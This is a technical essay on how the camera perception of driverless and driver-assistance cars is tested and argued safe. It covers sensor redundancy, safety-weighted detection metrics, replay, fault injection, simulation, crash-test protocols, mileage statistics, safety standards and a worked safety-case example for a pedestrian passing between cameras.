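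The second premise is that sensors can disagree, and the car then has to decide which one to trust. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, accept that redundancy alone doesn't solve this. They run several networks at once and vote out any whose output differs too much from the others. If a monitor finds an object unlike the training data, the car switches to a simpler lidar method that recognises objects by fixed rules about size and shape. The vote helps only if most of the networks are right. An extra sensor also brings faults of its own. In the fault-injection tests, a misaligned camera rarely led to a safety violation, while a misaligned lidar was among the most dangerous faults.

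If a camera system misses a stopped lorry that radar detects, the disagreement between them is the car's only warning. Without the radar, the cameras would still miss the lorry and the car would have no warning. Developers can judge whether a second sensor is worth having by counting how many dangerous misses it corrects and how often it causes needless braking.

Cost is the third premise. If an expensive system prevents half of all crashes in a million cars, and a cheaper one prevents 40% in three million similar cars, the cheaper system prevents more than twice as many crashes in total. This argument holds only if the cheaper system is safer than the driving it replaces, and the higher total doesn't help a pedestrian whom a second sensor would have detected. Developers can also narrow the price difference by using fewer sensors, as Waymo did with its latest system.

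Ferreira and Fallahi looked for savings in the design of a hypothetical driverless vehicle that still had to meet its safety requirements after faults. Removing parts alone saved little, and the best design, found by moving or combining functions, cut lifetime cost by 5.55%. That figure depends on made-up inputs, so it isn't evidence about real prices. Data on prices and crashes could show how large the trade-off between cost and safety is, but not how much extra risk to one person is acceptable for a benefit to others.

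The final premise is that cheaper cars collect more recordings, which improve the network. This is most convincing for unfamiliar objects, since a larger fleet will encounter more overturned trailers and people in costumes. It is much weaker for glare, because no amount of training recovers a pedestrian from saturated pixels. Tesla's photon-counting claim would answer part of this objection if tests confirmed it. Using the same network everywhere also creates a risk, since one gap in its training affects every car. Developers could test the premise by plotting misses against the amount of training data, separately for rare objects and for poor visibility. If the curve for glare levels off while many misses remain, more driving of the same kind won't fix them.

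### The case for adding radar or lidar

Supporters of mixed sensing point out that radar and lidar measure distance, which camera software has to infer. Cao and colleagues' results are good evidence that a second kind of sensor finds many objects that a camera detector misses. This advantage may shrink as camera networks improve. In the same study, better camera detectors missed fewer of the objects that lidar found, although the lidar detector still had the higher overall score.

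*TransCAR* (2023) reports that radar missed far more small objects than lidar did on nuScenes, partly because radar's beams are wide and its vertical field of view is narrow. Adding radar still significantly improved detection from images. The researchers suggest mounting the radar on the roof to reduce the misses, so results from one car's radar don't show what radar can do in general.

A second premise, on which Waymo relies, is that the sensors fail in different conditions. This is clearly true in darkness. In direct sun, radar is the safer backup because it keeps measuring distance when a camera is dazzled, whereas strong light can also saturate a lidar. Neither radar nor lidar reliably reveals a child behind a van. The premise therefore has to be tested separately for each condition, with the sensors the car will carry.

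Mixed sensing is also meant to keep the car safe when one kind of sensor fails, but it can't if the software depends on that sensor, as BEVFusion did on its lidar. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) found the same dependence in detectors that combine lidar and cameras. Weast's separate systems avoid it, but each has to be good enough to drive alone, and a radar-and-lidar system can't read a traffic light.

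A developer whose cars carry all these sensors can test much of this by running the camera software and the radar or lidar software separately on the same recordings, then counting the encounters in which each would have reacted too late and those in which both would have. Sorting the encounters by glare, fog, darkness and occlusion would show where a second sensor helps. Joint failures would be rare in any system fit for the road, so their count would be small and uncertain. The count would also apply only to the software versions tested, because retraining both channels on the same new data could give them new shared errors.

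## What tests before deployment can show

Suppose two camera systems have the same mAP of 0.70. System A scores 0.60 on cars and 0.80 on pedestrians because it misses parked cars about 50 m away. System B scores 0.80 on cars and 0.60 on pedestrians because it misses people within 10 m, where the front camera's view meets a side camera's. A vehicle using System A still has several seconds to detect the parked cars, but one using System B may hit someone. A developer who compares only mAP has no reason to prefer System A.

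### How hard the car would have to brake

A more useful score weighs each error by its effect on driving. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard a car would have to brake for an object that its software missed. For a stationary object in the car's path, the required deceleration is

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2\,(R - v\,t_r)}$$

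where v is the car's speed, R the distance to the object and t_r the delay before braking starts, which they set at 0.3 s. At 30 km/h, a parked car 50 m ahead requires only 0.7 m/s², even if it is in the car's own lane. A pedestrian 10 m ahead requires 4.6 m/s², which Kaul and colleagues class as critical. If the software still misses the pedestrian at 5 m, the figure is 13.9 m/s², well above the 10 m/s² they take as the limit for emergency braking. Each miss is scored by the highest value it reaches.

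False detections get a separate score, the total speed the car would lose by braking for them. In one recording, a false detection about 20 m ahead lasted 19 s and would have slowed the car by 26 km/h. Duration matters when comparing systems. On nuScenes, the tracker AB3DMOT produced fewer false detections of cars than CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but the car would have lost about 50% more speed in total by braking for them.

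Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds for concern. However, the filter used to check whether a collision is possible doesn't account for lanes and road edges. About 90% of the missed cars rated critical on nuScenes were outside the autonomous car's path, typically more than 20 m to the side. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to find failures worth inspecting, not to certify a system. All three systems they tested used lidar, so the percentages don't apply to camera-only systems, though the braking formula does.

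### A box in the wrong place

Some position errors are more dangerous than others. Suppose the back of a lorry is 20 m ahead, and one detector puts it at 18 m and another at 22 m. nuScenes scoring treats the two errors alike, but the second detector makes the car brake too late.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that separates the two cases. The score is the share of the real object that the predicted box covers, as seen from the car, multiplied by the ratio of true to predicted distance, which is capped at 1. The box at 18 m covers the whole back of the lorry and scores 1. A box of the right size at 22 m covers about 83% of it, and the distance ratio is 0.91, so it scores 0.75. A box that is much too close also scores 1, although it could cause needless braking, so the full measure averages this score with NDS.

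Liao and colleagues compared several measures with the collision rates of simulated cars. The correlation was 0.70 for mAP, 0.81 for NDS and 0.93 for the combined measure. mAP therefore accounts for about half of the variation in collision rates (0.70 squared), and the combined measure for about 86% (0.93 squared). These figures come from one simulation study, and a different planner might change them.

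They also retrained SparseDrive, an end-to-end system that uses camera images, to give more weight to the near side of each object. On nuScenes, its collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078% and its NDS from 52.4% to 51.5%. A developer choosing by NDS would have rejected the version with fewer collisions. The test checks planned paths against recorded traffic, which can't react to the car, so it doesn't predict a crash rate on the road.

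### Comparing plans instead of boxes

Another approach is to ask how much the detection errors change the car's plan. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced a measure called planning KL-divergence, or PKL. A neural network learns from recorded driving to predict where the car will go, given the objects around it. It makes one prediction from the true objects o* and another from the detector's output A(s), and PKL adds up the differences over the next few seconds:

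$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{0<\Delta<T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta}\,|\,o^*)\;\|\;p(x_{t+\Delta}\,|\,A(s))\big)$$

Here x is the car's position, and D_KL measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A perfect detector scores 0. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) describes a version that looks 4 s ahead. System A's missed parked cars would hardly change the plan, while System B's missed pedestrians should change it a great deal.

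However, a planner that barely reacts to pedestrians would give System B a good score. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner, and that testers have to verify the planner first. PKL also counts harmless changes, such as passing a parked van on a slightly different line.

### Where, how hidden and for how long

Even a safety-weighted average can hide a weak region. If a system misses 20% of objects where two views overlap and 10% elsewhere, and a tenth of all objects are in the overlap, its overall miss rate is 11%. Testers therefore need separate scores for each view boundary, broken down by distance and object type.

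Occluded objects also need separate scores. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) distinguishes safe misses from unsafe ones, but its score leaves out occluded objects. It is reasonable not to penalize a detector for failing to see through a van, but the score then doesn't measure the risk to a child behind the van. Testers can report recall at each level of visibility for people who are partly hidden. When someone is fully hidden, they can check whether the software marks the space as unobserved and whether the car slows down.

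The duration of a miss can matter more than the number of missed images. Suppose a pedestrian is in view for 10 s, the cameras take 20 images per second, and two systems each miss the pedestrian in 20 of the 200 images, which gives both a recall of 90%. One system misses every tenth image, so its tracker easily bridges the gaps. The other misses 20 in a row while the pedestrian passes from one camera's view to the next, and at 30 km/h the car travels 8.3 m in that second.

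*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) includes detection time in a single score with five grades, from insufficient to excellent. It also points out that a good grade doesn't guarantee a safe car, because prediction and planning matter just as much.

### Replaying recorded drives

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) divides perception testing into criteria and metrics, scenarios, and reference data. Testers need reference data, which record what was really there, to tell what the system missed.

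In a replay test, engineers run new software on recorded sensor data. This is the cheapest way to test combined views with real images. The recordings contain real lens distortion, vibration and glare, and engineers can compare two software versions on recordings of the same pedestrians. Replay works well for finding duplicate objects, lost identities and jumps in position at the boundaries between camera views.

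Replaying recorded images works only if the replay preserves the time at which each image reached the computer. If the replay program groups the images into complete sets, it removes the delays that cause timing errors in the car. The recordings also depend on the camera layout. Moving a side camera 20 cm changes the blind wedge and the overlap between cameras, and old recordings can't show what the camera would have captured from its new position.

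The larger limitation of replaying recorded drives is that the new software can't affect what the car does. If the software would have braked 2 s earlier, the images that follow still come from a car that kept going. Replay can therefore show that the software detected a pedestrian earlier, but not what would have happened next.

Reference data have gaps too. Human labellers may overlook a partly hidden person, especially if they work from the same images as the software. Lidar on the recording car helps, but a van that hides a person from the cameras can also hide them from the lidar. A second vehicle or a roadside sensor could supply the hidden person's position.

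### Injecting errors on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately introducing a fault or error to see how the system responds. Engineers can inject faults into the images, for example by blacking out a camera, or into the calibration, by changing the stored angles. Such tests show how perception degrades. To find out which errors lead to collisions, engineers can alter the perception output before it reaches the planner.

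Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, did this in a simulated driverless car crossing a street with five approaching vehicles that had right of way. They ran 18,356 simulations, 9,661 of them with injected errors:

| Injected error | Size | Significantly more collisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | one of three chosen vehicles | yes |
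| Blind sector on the left | 40–60° wide | yes |
| Rotated positions | 5–25° | yes |
| Phantom vehicle | one vehicle | yes |
| Delay | about 0.29 or 0.58 s | yes |
| Wrong distance to the junction | up to 100% | no |

Despite the last result, distance errors did significantly reduce the smallest gap between the car and other vehicles. In each run, the same percentage error applied to every approaching vehicle, so errors that differ between cameras might have a different effect.

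The study used no camera images, so a developer can't use it to estimate how often a real system makes these errors. Even the smallest rotation tested, 5°, is a large error for a camera fixed to a car. The study also covered only one junction and one planner, so the results may not apply to a child near a parked van.

The method suits view boundaries well, because engineers can inject the specific errors that occur there. They could delete a cyclist for half a second as the rider passes from the rear-left view to the front-left, duplicate the rider, or shift the rider's position by 2 m. They could increase each error until the car drives unsafely to find the largest error the planner tolerates, then use replay to measure how often perception exceeds that limit. The results would cover only the errors the engineers thought to inject.

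### Simulated images have to agree

To test perception and planning together, a simulator has to produce new images whenever the car brakes or turns. A multi-camera simulator has to produce several at once, and they have to be consistent with each other. If a pedestrian wears a red coat in the front image and a blue one in the front-right image, the software may fail to match the pedestrian across the two views for a reason that wouldn't occur on the road.

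Errors in geometry are harder to notice. With the 1 m camera spacing used earlier, a pedestrian 20 m away shifts by 57 pixels between two overlapping images. If the simulator shifts the pedestrian by only 50 pixels, the distance calculated from the two images is 23 m, even though each image looks perfect by itself. Images must also be consistent over time. If a pedestrian's position wobbles by 20 cm between images taken 0.1 s apart, the pedestrian's measured velocity is off by 2 m/s.

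Engineers can measure agreement between cameras by matching points where the views overlap, such as the corner of a window, and calculating how many pixels each match lies from where the camera geometry allows it to be. To check agreement over time, they can track a fixed object, such as a lamp post, and see whether it stays in one place after they correct for the car's motion. General image quality scores mostly compare how generated and real images look, so they can miss both kinds of disagreement.

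The most relevant check of a simulator is to recreate a recorded drive in it and run the same detector on the real and simulated images. The overall scores should match, and the detector should miss the same objects in both sets, particularly at the boundaries between camera views. If it misses 5% of pedestrians in both sets but different ones in each, the simulator can't be trusted to find dangerous cases.

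A simulation can also be too consistent. If every virtual camera is perfectly aligned and captures images at the same moment, a system may track objects correctly from one camera to the next in every test and still fail in a car with a sagging camera mount. Engineers have to add realistic calibration errors, delays and rolling-shutter effects to the simulation.

Recent simulators that use neural networks to produce images can generate coordinated views for several cameras. Wayve's GAIA-2 (2025) generates video for up to five cameras and lets engineers specify the weather, other road users and the car's own movements. The Waymo World Model (2026) produces camera images together with lidar data. Other neural simulators reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions and render it from new positions. Using one reconstruction helps the views agree, but the images usually get worse as the simulated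 car moves away from the recorded path. For both kinds, realistic video is weaker evidence that a simulator is suitable for testing than a perception system missing the same objects in simulated and real footage.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, makes a similar distinction in its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026). Manufacturers can use simulation to predict how a car will perform in the programme's standard crash-avoidance tests, but they must provide data from real driving for changes that affect perception, such as rain, low sun or an unusual-looking pedestrian.

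### A child behind two parked vehicles

Track tests use real cameras, real brakes and a dummy that the car can safely hit. Euro NCAP and US regulators each have a test in which a child dummy steps out from behind two parked vehicles. Both tests assess automatic emergency braking in cars with a driver, whatever sensors the cars carry. The US rule is *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) gives layouts for variants of the European test.

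| | Euro NCAP | US rule |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Safety rating | Legal requirement, for most cars built from September 2029 |
| Car's speed | 10–60 km/h | 10–50 km/h |
| Child's speed | 5 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Light | Day and night | Day |
| Parked vehicles | 1 m from the side of the car | At least 2.2 m from the centre of the car's path |
| Result | More points for a lower impact speed | Car must not touch the dummy |

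Whether a car can stop in time depends heavily on the child's speed. At 5 km/h, the dummy takes about 1.6 s to cover the 2.2 m in the US test. A car at 50 km/h travels 22 m in that time and, with the European Commission's braking values, needs 19.5 m to stop, so it can just avoid the dummy. A child running at 3 m/s would cover the same 2.2 m in 0.73 s, leaving the car only 10 m, so a car that passes the test could still hit a running child.

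Euro NCAP's variants make the scene less predictable. In one, the dummy starts 3 m from the impact point instead of 4 m, and Euro NCAP may pick this variant at random for its regular checks. Two others rearrange the parked vehicles so that the dummy walks out between them or the larger one is next to the dummy's path. Laboratories run these two only if Euro NCAP asks for them. Otherwise, the manufacturer provides data from real driving.

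Manufacturers predict the result for every combination of speed and impact point, and Euro NCAP tests a random selection of those combinations to check the predictions. The obstructed-child test normally gets five checks by day and five at night. Random selection makes it hard to tune a car to a few known runs, but ten runs are unlikely to reveal a rare failure. A car that fails once in 100 runs would pass all ten about 90% of the time.

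The tests also leave out many of the conditions that are hardest for cameras. The US rule excludes rain, fog, smoke and dirty sensors, as well as driving towards or away from the sun when it is less than 15° above the horizon and within 25° of the car's direction. The rule requires the car to warn its driver if a sensor obstruction degrades its performance, but includes no test of that warning. Euro NCAP considers low sun, but relies on manufacturers' field data to do so. Its robustness conditions together account for only 0.25 of the 2.5 points for the obstructed-child scenario.

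These tests reveal little about combined views because a 70° front camera can keep the child in view by itself. Two road users on a collision course stay at nearly the same angle to each other until one of them brakes or turns. With the child at 5 km/h and the car at 10 km/h or more, that angle is at most about 27° from straight ahead, which is within the camera's view. A car could pass with all its side cameras switched off if its software could run without them.

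Euro NCAP's turning tests are more useful here because the car turns towards a pedestrian or cyclist at 10–25 km/h, and its rotation can move the person from one camera's view into another's. Hoss and colleagues also point to a UN rule on automated lane keeping that calls for tests with small targets, such as pedestrians, near the edges of the required field of view. To test handoff directly, a developer could have a cyclist overtake a slowly moving car, or have a child walk along the side of a stationary car, through the blind wedge, before the car pulls away.

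### Supervised driving on public roads

Driving with a trained supervisor exposes the complete system to unplanned situations, including thousands of real handoffs. It can reveal that a camera loosens after a month on rough roads or that the degradation detector misses a film of winter salt. It is also the only one of these tests in which other people respond naturally to the car.

Most pedestrians the camera system misses stay on the pavement, so the supervisor has no reason to intervene and the error doesn't appear in the record of interventions. Test cars can carry lidar as a reference, even if the production car will have only cameras. Engineers can then search the recordings for people the lidar detected but the camera system missed.

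Interventions are also hard to interpret. When a supervisor brakes, nobody knows whether the system would have braked half a second later. Engineers can simulate the rest of the encounter, but the result depends on the simulator. Interventions may become less frequent because the system has improved, because supervisors trust it more, or because the routes have become easier.

### Thirty million hours without an event

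Miles driven without a crash seem the most direct evidence of safety, but serious crashes are so rare that the evidence builds up slowly. If serious events occur at random at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of having none in T hours is e^(−λT). The highest rate still compatible with an event-free record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

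A developer needs 30 million hours of driving without an event to show that the rate is below 1 in 10 million hours, which is the order of magnitude of the EU's indicative risk figure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take 34 years. If one event occurs, the developer needs about 47 million hours in total, even if the system is as safe as the developer believes.

Kalra and Paddock reached a similar conclusion for the RAND Corporation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that driverless cars are no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

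These totals also don't show differences between conditions. If 2% of the 30 million hours involve driving into low sun, the developer has 600,000 hours of evidence about low sun. For that condition, the same formula supports only the claim that the rate is below 1 in 200,000 hours. Thirty million hours in sunny weather at midday would provide no evidence about low sun.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* calls trying to prove safety by road testing alone the "approval trap". It proposes testing the parts and calculating the risk of the whole from the results. In its example of a camera, a lidar and a radar that vote on whether to brake, 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian give the same estimated failure rate as about 100,000 successful stops by the complete car. This hundredfold reduction in testing depends on the sensors failing independently, which two cameras facing the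 same low sun would not do.

Developers can also count events more common than crashes, such as pedestrians detected too late for gentle braking. The formula works for encounters as well as hours, so 3,000 handoffs without a lost track show that the loss rate is below 1 in 1,000. Testing that many handoffs is achievable, but the developer then has to establish how often a lost track leads to a crash.

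### What an update does to old mileage

The formula assumes that the system stays the same. Suppose 1,000 cars drive 10 hours a day and receive new software every eight weeks. They drive 560,000 hours on each version, and if no failures occur, that supports a failure rate below about 1 in 190,000 hours. Fifty versions give 28 million hours, but those hours come from a mixture of old systems, not the one now in the cars.

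A small change can have wide effects. Retraining a neural network on more pictures of cyclists also alters the settings it uses for pedestrians. The new version may be better on average but still lose people at a boundary between camera views that the old version handled well. A new windscreen or camera lens can cause the same problem because it changes every image.

Test miles driven before a software update still provide some evidence afterward. Engineers can replay the old recordings with the new software and look for pedestrians whom only the old version detected. If a change affects only the parking display, they may be able to show that it can't influence driving. But replay can't reproduce the new version's own driving. If it drives faster or closer to parked cars, it will meet situations that the recordings don't contain.

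### Nobody has the full list of scenarios

Because evidence from mileage accumulates slowly, developers also try to cover the situations that matter. Scenario coverage is the share of a defined set of situations that the tests include. For a car near a parked van, the set might combine five speeds, four distances, three kinds of pedestrian, three light levels and two states of the camera lens, which already makes 360 tests.

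Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, apply this idea to degraded cameras. They sort the causes of bad images into five groups and list the possible combinations within each group, leaving out those that can't occur:

| Group | Examples | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Misaligned sensor, impure lens | 72 |
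| Ageing | Worn electronics, loose mounting | 36 |
| Use | Scratches, dirt, minor impacts | 108 |
| Environment | Saturated pixels, extreme temperature | 12 |
| Interaction with the car | Windscreen distortion, unstable power | 24 |

Each combination becomes a condition under which the system must meet a requirement, such as detecting pedestrians near a crossing from 50 m away. Testing each group separately takes 252 combinations. If the groups can combine freely, there are about 81 million, not counting differences in roads, traffic or pedestrians. On a car with several cameras, each camera can also be in a different state. Developers therefore have to choose which combinations to test, and they may leave out a dangerous one.

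The list also omits ghost images caused by reflections. Shahbeigi and colleagues exclude causes that only delay or drop images, because these don't alter the content of any single image. But in a multi-camera car, a late image can make a crossing vehicle appear in two places at once, so a list that is adequate for one camera may not be enough.

The more serious problem is situations that nobody has thought of. A developer can report that tests cover 100% of a list of situations, but that percentage doesn't measure how much of the real world the list covers. A pedestrian thrown into the car's lane by another vehicle might not have been on anyone's list before the Cruise crash.

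Statistics can partly show how complete a list of unusual events is. Suppose a test fleet records 10,000 unusual events and engineers sort them into 400 kinds, 120 of which have occurred only once. The standard Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next unusual event is of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once by the total number of events. Here that is 120/10,000, or 1.2%. If the fleet records 100 unusual events a day, it should meet about one new kind every day, a strong sign that the list is far from complete.

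A lower figure would be encouraging, but it depends on how the engineers define a kind of event. If they file every hidden pedestrian under "occlusion", new kinds soon stop appearing, even though a child behind a van and a worker in a trench need different responses. The estimate also applies only to the places and seasons in which the fleet drove, and to events that a person or software recognised as unusual. The count may therefore omit a pedestrian whom the cameras missed but the car passed safely.

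## Building the safety case for a multi-camera system

No single test shows that a car is safe, so a developer has to explain how the replays, simulations, track tests and road miles together support that conclusion. The usual format is a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment.

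The claim is the statement that the developer wants to establish. The evidence is material such as test reports and camera drawings, and the argument is the reasoning for why this evidence supports the claim. The assumptions are conditions that the developer takes as given in the argument, such as a dry road.

In a short example from UL Standards & Engagement, the case for avoiding pedestrians rests on the car manoeuvring around detected pedestrians and stopping if it can't. Good test reports for both actions aren't enough, because the actions apply only to pedestrians the car has detected. The case also needs a claim that the car detects people in time, with its own evidence.

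### What each standard covers

Four standards deal with different parts of the argument.

| Standard | Question for the developer | Example in a multi-camera car |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Could a fault in the electronics or software make the car dangerous, and what prevents or controls it? | A side camera loses power |
| ISO 21448 | Could the car be dangerous although nothing is broken? | Low sun hides a pedestrian |
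| ISO/PAS 8800 | Could errors in a machine-learned part make the car dangerous? | The training images contain few people cut off by the image edge |
| UL 4600 | Is the safety argument complete, with evidence for every part? | The case omits what happens when a pedestrian changes cameras |

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), explains that ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and deals with departures from that function. A detector that misses one pedestrian in ten, as its designers expected, has no fault in the sense of ISO 26262, so the misses fall under ISO 21448.

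ISO 21448 also covers insufficiencies of AI algorithms, so it overlaps with ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). ISO/PAS 8800 describes properties of AI systems that developers can use in a safety argument. It concentrates on machine learning but doesn't cover deep neural networks in detail, which most camera perception uses.

UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), applies to vehicles that operate without human supervision, so it doesn't cover driver assistance. According to UL, the developer has to argue that its mix of analysis, simulation, track tests and road tests is adequate, for the first version and for each software update. The standard doesn't require lidar or a fixed number of test miles. Companies may use it as guidance without seeking certification, and UL Standards & Engagement reports that Waymo and Aurora refer to it in their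 safety case documents.

All three ISO documents are under revision. The current ISO 26262 dates from 2018. A 12-week vote on the draft of one part of its successor, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, began on 14 October 2026. The draft still excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a fault-free system does its job. ISO began studying a working draft of the next ISO 21448 on 3 July 2026. It also plans to turn ISO/PAS 8800 into a series, and on 7 October 2026 it registered two parts. One covers vocabulary. The other, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, covers general requirements that later parts can refine for methods such as machine learning. UL 4600 has had no new edition since March 2023.

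The main addition of 2025 is ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, which gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating the safety of an ADS. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for Levels 3 to 5 and uses UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 to fill the gap.

### From a hazard to an accepted risk

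ISO 21448 sets out a cycle for risks that exist without any fault. For a driverless car that turns right at junctions, it would run roughly as follows:

1. The developer specifies what the car should do, and where.
2. Engineers identify a hazard, such as the car turning into a pedestrian who is crossing the side street. They evaluate the risk and set a criterion for how much of it may remain.
3. They look for functional insufficiencies and for the triggering conditions that could expose them.
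4. If the car's response to those conditions is unacceptable, they improve the system or restrict its use, for example by lowering its speed in turns. In driver assistance, they could also have the car hand control back to the driver.
5. They test the hazardous scenarios they know about and estimate the risk from those they don't.
6. They recommend for or against release.
7. After release, they monitor the cars and return to the earlier steps when a new problem appears.

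*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Bosch engineers, traces the chain of causes in step 3 back to its source. For example, if few training images show people cut off by the edge of the frame, the network may miss a pedestrian there, and the car may turn into the street.

A wrong output doesn't always cause harm. If a network mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for another sign that also requires stopping, the car still stops. Abrecht and colleagues advise starting from the causes of a wrong output, because the same output can have several causes that need different remedies. For example, more images of people at the edge of the frame would help with truncation but not with glare.

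The criterion in step 2 can be a number. In the 2021 draft of the standard, ISO gives the example of one accident per so many kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists several principles for choosing it, including that the new system should be at least as good as what it replaces and that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. These two can conflict. A car that hits fewer pedestrians than human drivers do would meet the first principle, but it could fail the second if a cheap extra camera would prevent half of the remaining collisions.

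The standard leaves that choice to the developer. Experts at a 2024 seminar complained that it still gives no guidance on how safe is safe enough, according to *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues.

### Hazards from parts rated as not safety-relevant

Engineers using ISO 26262 rate a hazard by its severity (1 to 3), its exposure (how often the situation arises, 1 to 4), and how hard it is for people to control (1 to 3). The standard's rating table amounts to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest Automotive Safety Integrity Level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is rated QM (quality management), meaning ordinary quality control is enough.

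Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm argue that a part that uses AI can affect safety even if it is rated QM, though developers often take that rating to mean it cannot. Their example is a driver-assistance feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car is on a similar road right beside a motorway, but its perception software places it on the motorway, so the car offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The system then calculates a wrong path, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle or an object.

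This hazard scores 2 on each scale, a total of 6, so it is QM. The stated reason is that the driver is responsible for using the feature only where it works. ISO 21448 has no such exemption for rare situations. As Abbaspour and colleagues apply it, any hazard that could injure someone and isn't generally controllable needs an assessment of the remaining risk.

The case shows that a QM rating doesn't establish that a part is safe enough under ISO 21448. The paper assumes that the remaining risk is too high and doesn't measure it, so the case doesn't show how dangerous such parts are in practice. Drivers with their hands off the wheel may react late, and one more point for controllability could have raised the rating to ASIL A. Even then, the work under ISO 26262 would have focused on faults, while the suspected cause here is a gap in what the network learned.

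The paper then derives nine requirements for the software as a proof of concept. One requires the software to be right at least 99% of the time and wrong no more than once in ten hours, but these two limits are inconsistent. Another requires five outputs a second, or 180,000 in ten hours, so the first limit allows 1,800 errors in that time and the second allows one. A safety case that cited only the 99% limit would look sound but be far too weak.

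Something similar could happen in a multi-camera car if a side camera rated QM for the parking display later supplied images for tracking pedestrians.

### A worked argument: a pedestrian who changes cameras

The following example is constructed for illustration, and the car and its targets are hypothetical.

A camera-only driverless car approaches a junction where it will turn right. A pedestrian stands at the right-hand corner ahead. As the car gets closer, the pedestrian passes from the front camera's view into the right-hand camera's, then steps into the side street as the car begins to turn. The claim is that a pedestrian passing from the front view to the side view is not lost for long enough to cause a collision.

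A safety requirement with the words "long enough" needs a number. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (Balu, Geissler et al., 2025) quotes an expert-written requirement, with no number, that worse camera tracking in rain "shall not lead to an incorrect estimation" of the state of other vehicles or obstacles. Every estimate is slightly incorrect, so a tester can't tell from this requirement when a system has failed.

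Suppose the pedestrian stops in the car's path at a distance D just as the system loses track. The car keeps its speed v during the loss, which lasts a time L, and then needs a further delay T before it brakes with deceleration β. It stops in time if

$$vL + vT + \frac{v^2}{2\beta} \le D \quad\Rightarrow\quad L \le \frac{D}{v} - \frac{v}{2\beta} - T$$

The European Commission's value of 6 m/s² is adequate for β. T is 0.65 s, which is 0.5 s for the software to confirm the pedestrian and start braking, plus 0.15 s for the braking to build up.

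| Speed | Tolerable loss, 4 m away | 6 m away | 8 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.56 s | 1.28 s | 2.00 s |
| 15 km/h | none | 0.44 s | 0.92 s |
| 20 km/h | none | none | 0.33 s |

The distance depends on how tight the turn is. On a circular path of radius r, a point s metres ahead along the path lies s/(2r) radians from straight ahead. A 70° front view extends 35°, or 0.61 radians, to each side. In a tight turn with a radius of 5 m, the edge of the view crosses the path about 6 m from the camera. The bonnet takes up about 2 m of that, leaving 4 m. At 15 km/h, that distance leaves no spare time, so the developer limits tight turns to 10 km/h and rounds the tolerable loss down to half a second.

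The argument then rests on six premises:

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Coverage: the side view begins before the front view ends | Camera drawings and measurements on finished cars |
| Calibration: both cameras place the pedestrian in nearly the same spot | Factory and workshop records, on-board checks |
| Detection: the software never misses ten images in a row, at 20 images per second | Replays of recorded crossings, with lidar as a reference |
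| Tracking: the pedestrian keeps one identity | Counts of lost and swapped identities in those crossings |
| Training data: the images include the kinds of people who use such junctions | An inventory by distance, pose, clothing and light |
| Monitoring: the car slows down when the side view is poor, and the fleet reports long losses | Tests with dirt and glare, fleet records |

**Coverage.** Drawings show where the cameras point but omit obstructions such as a van parked at a corner, which can hide a pedestrian from both cameras. The coverage claim therefore has to exclude hidden pedestrians, and the safety case needs a separate argument for them. Otherwise, the tracking and planning teams may each assume that the other has dealt with them.

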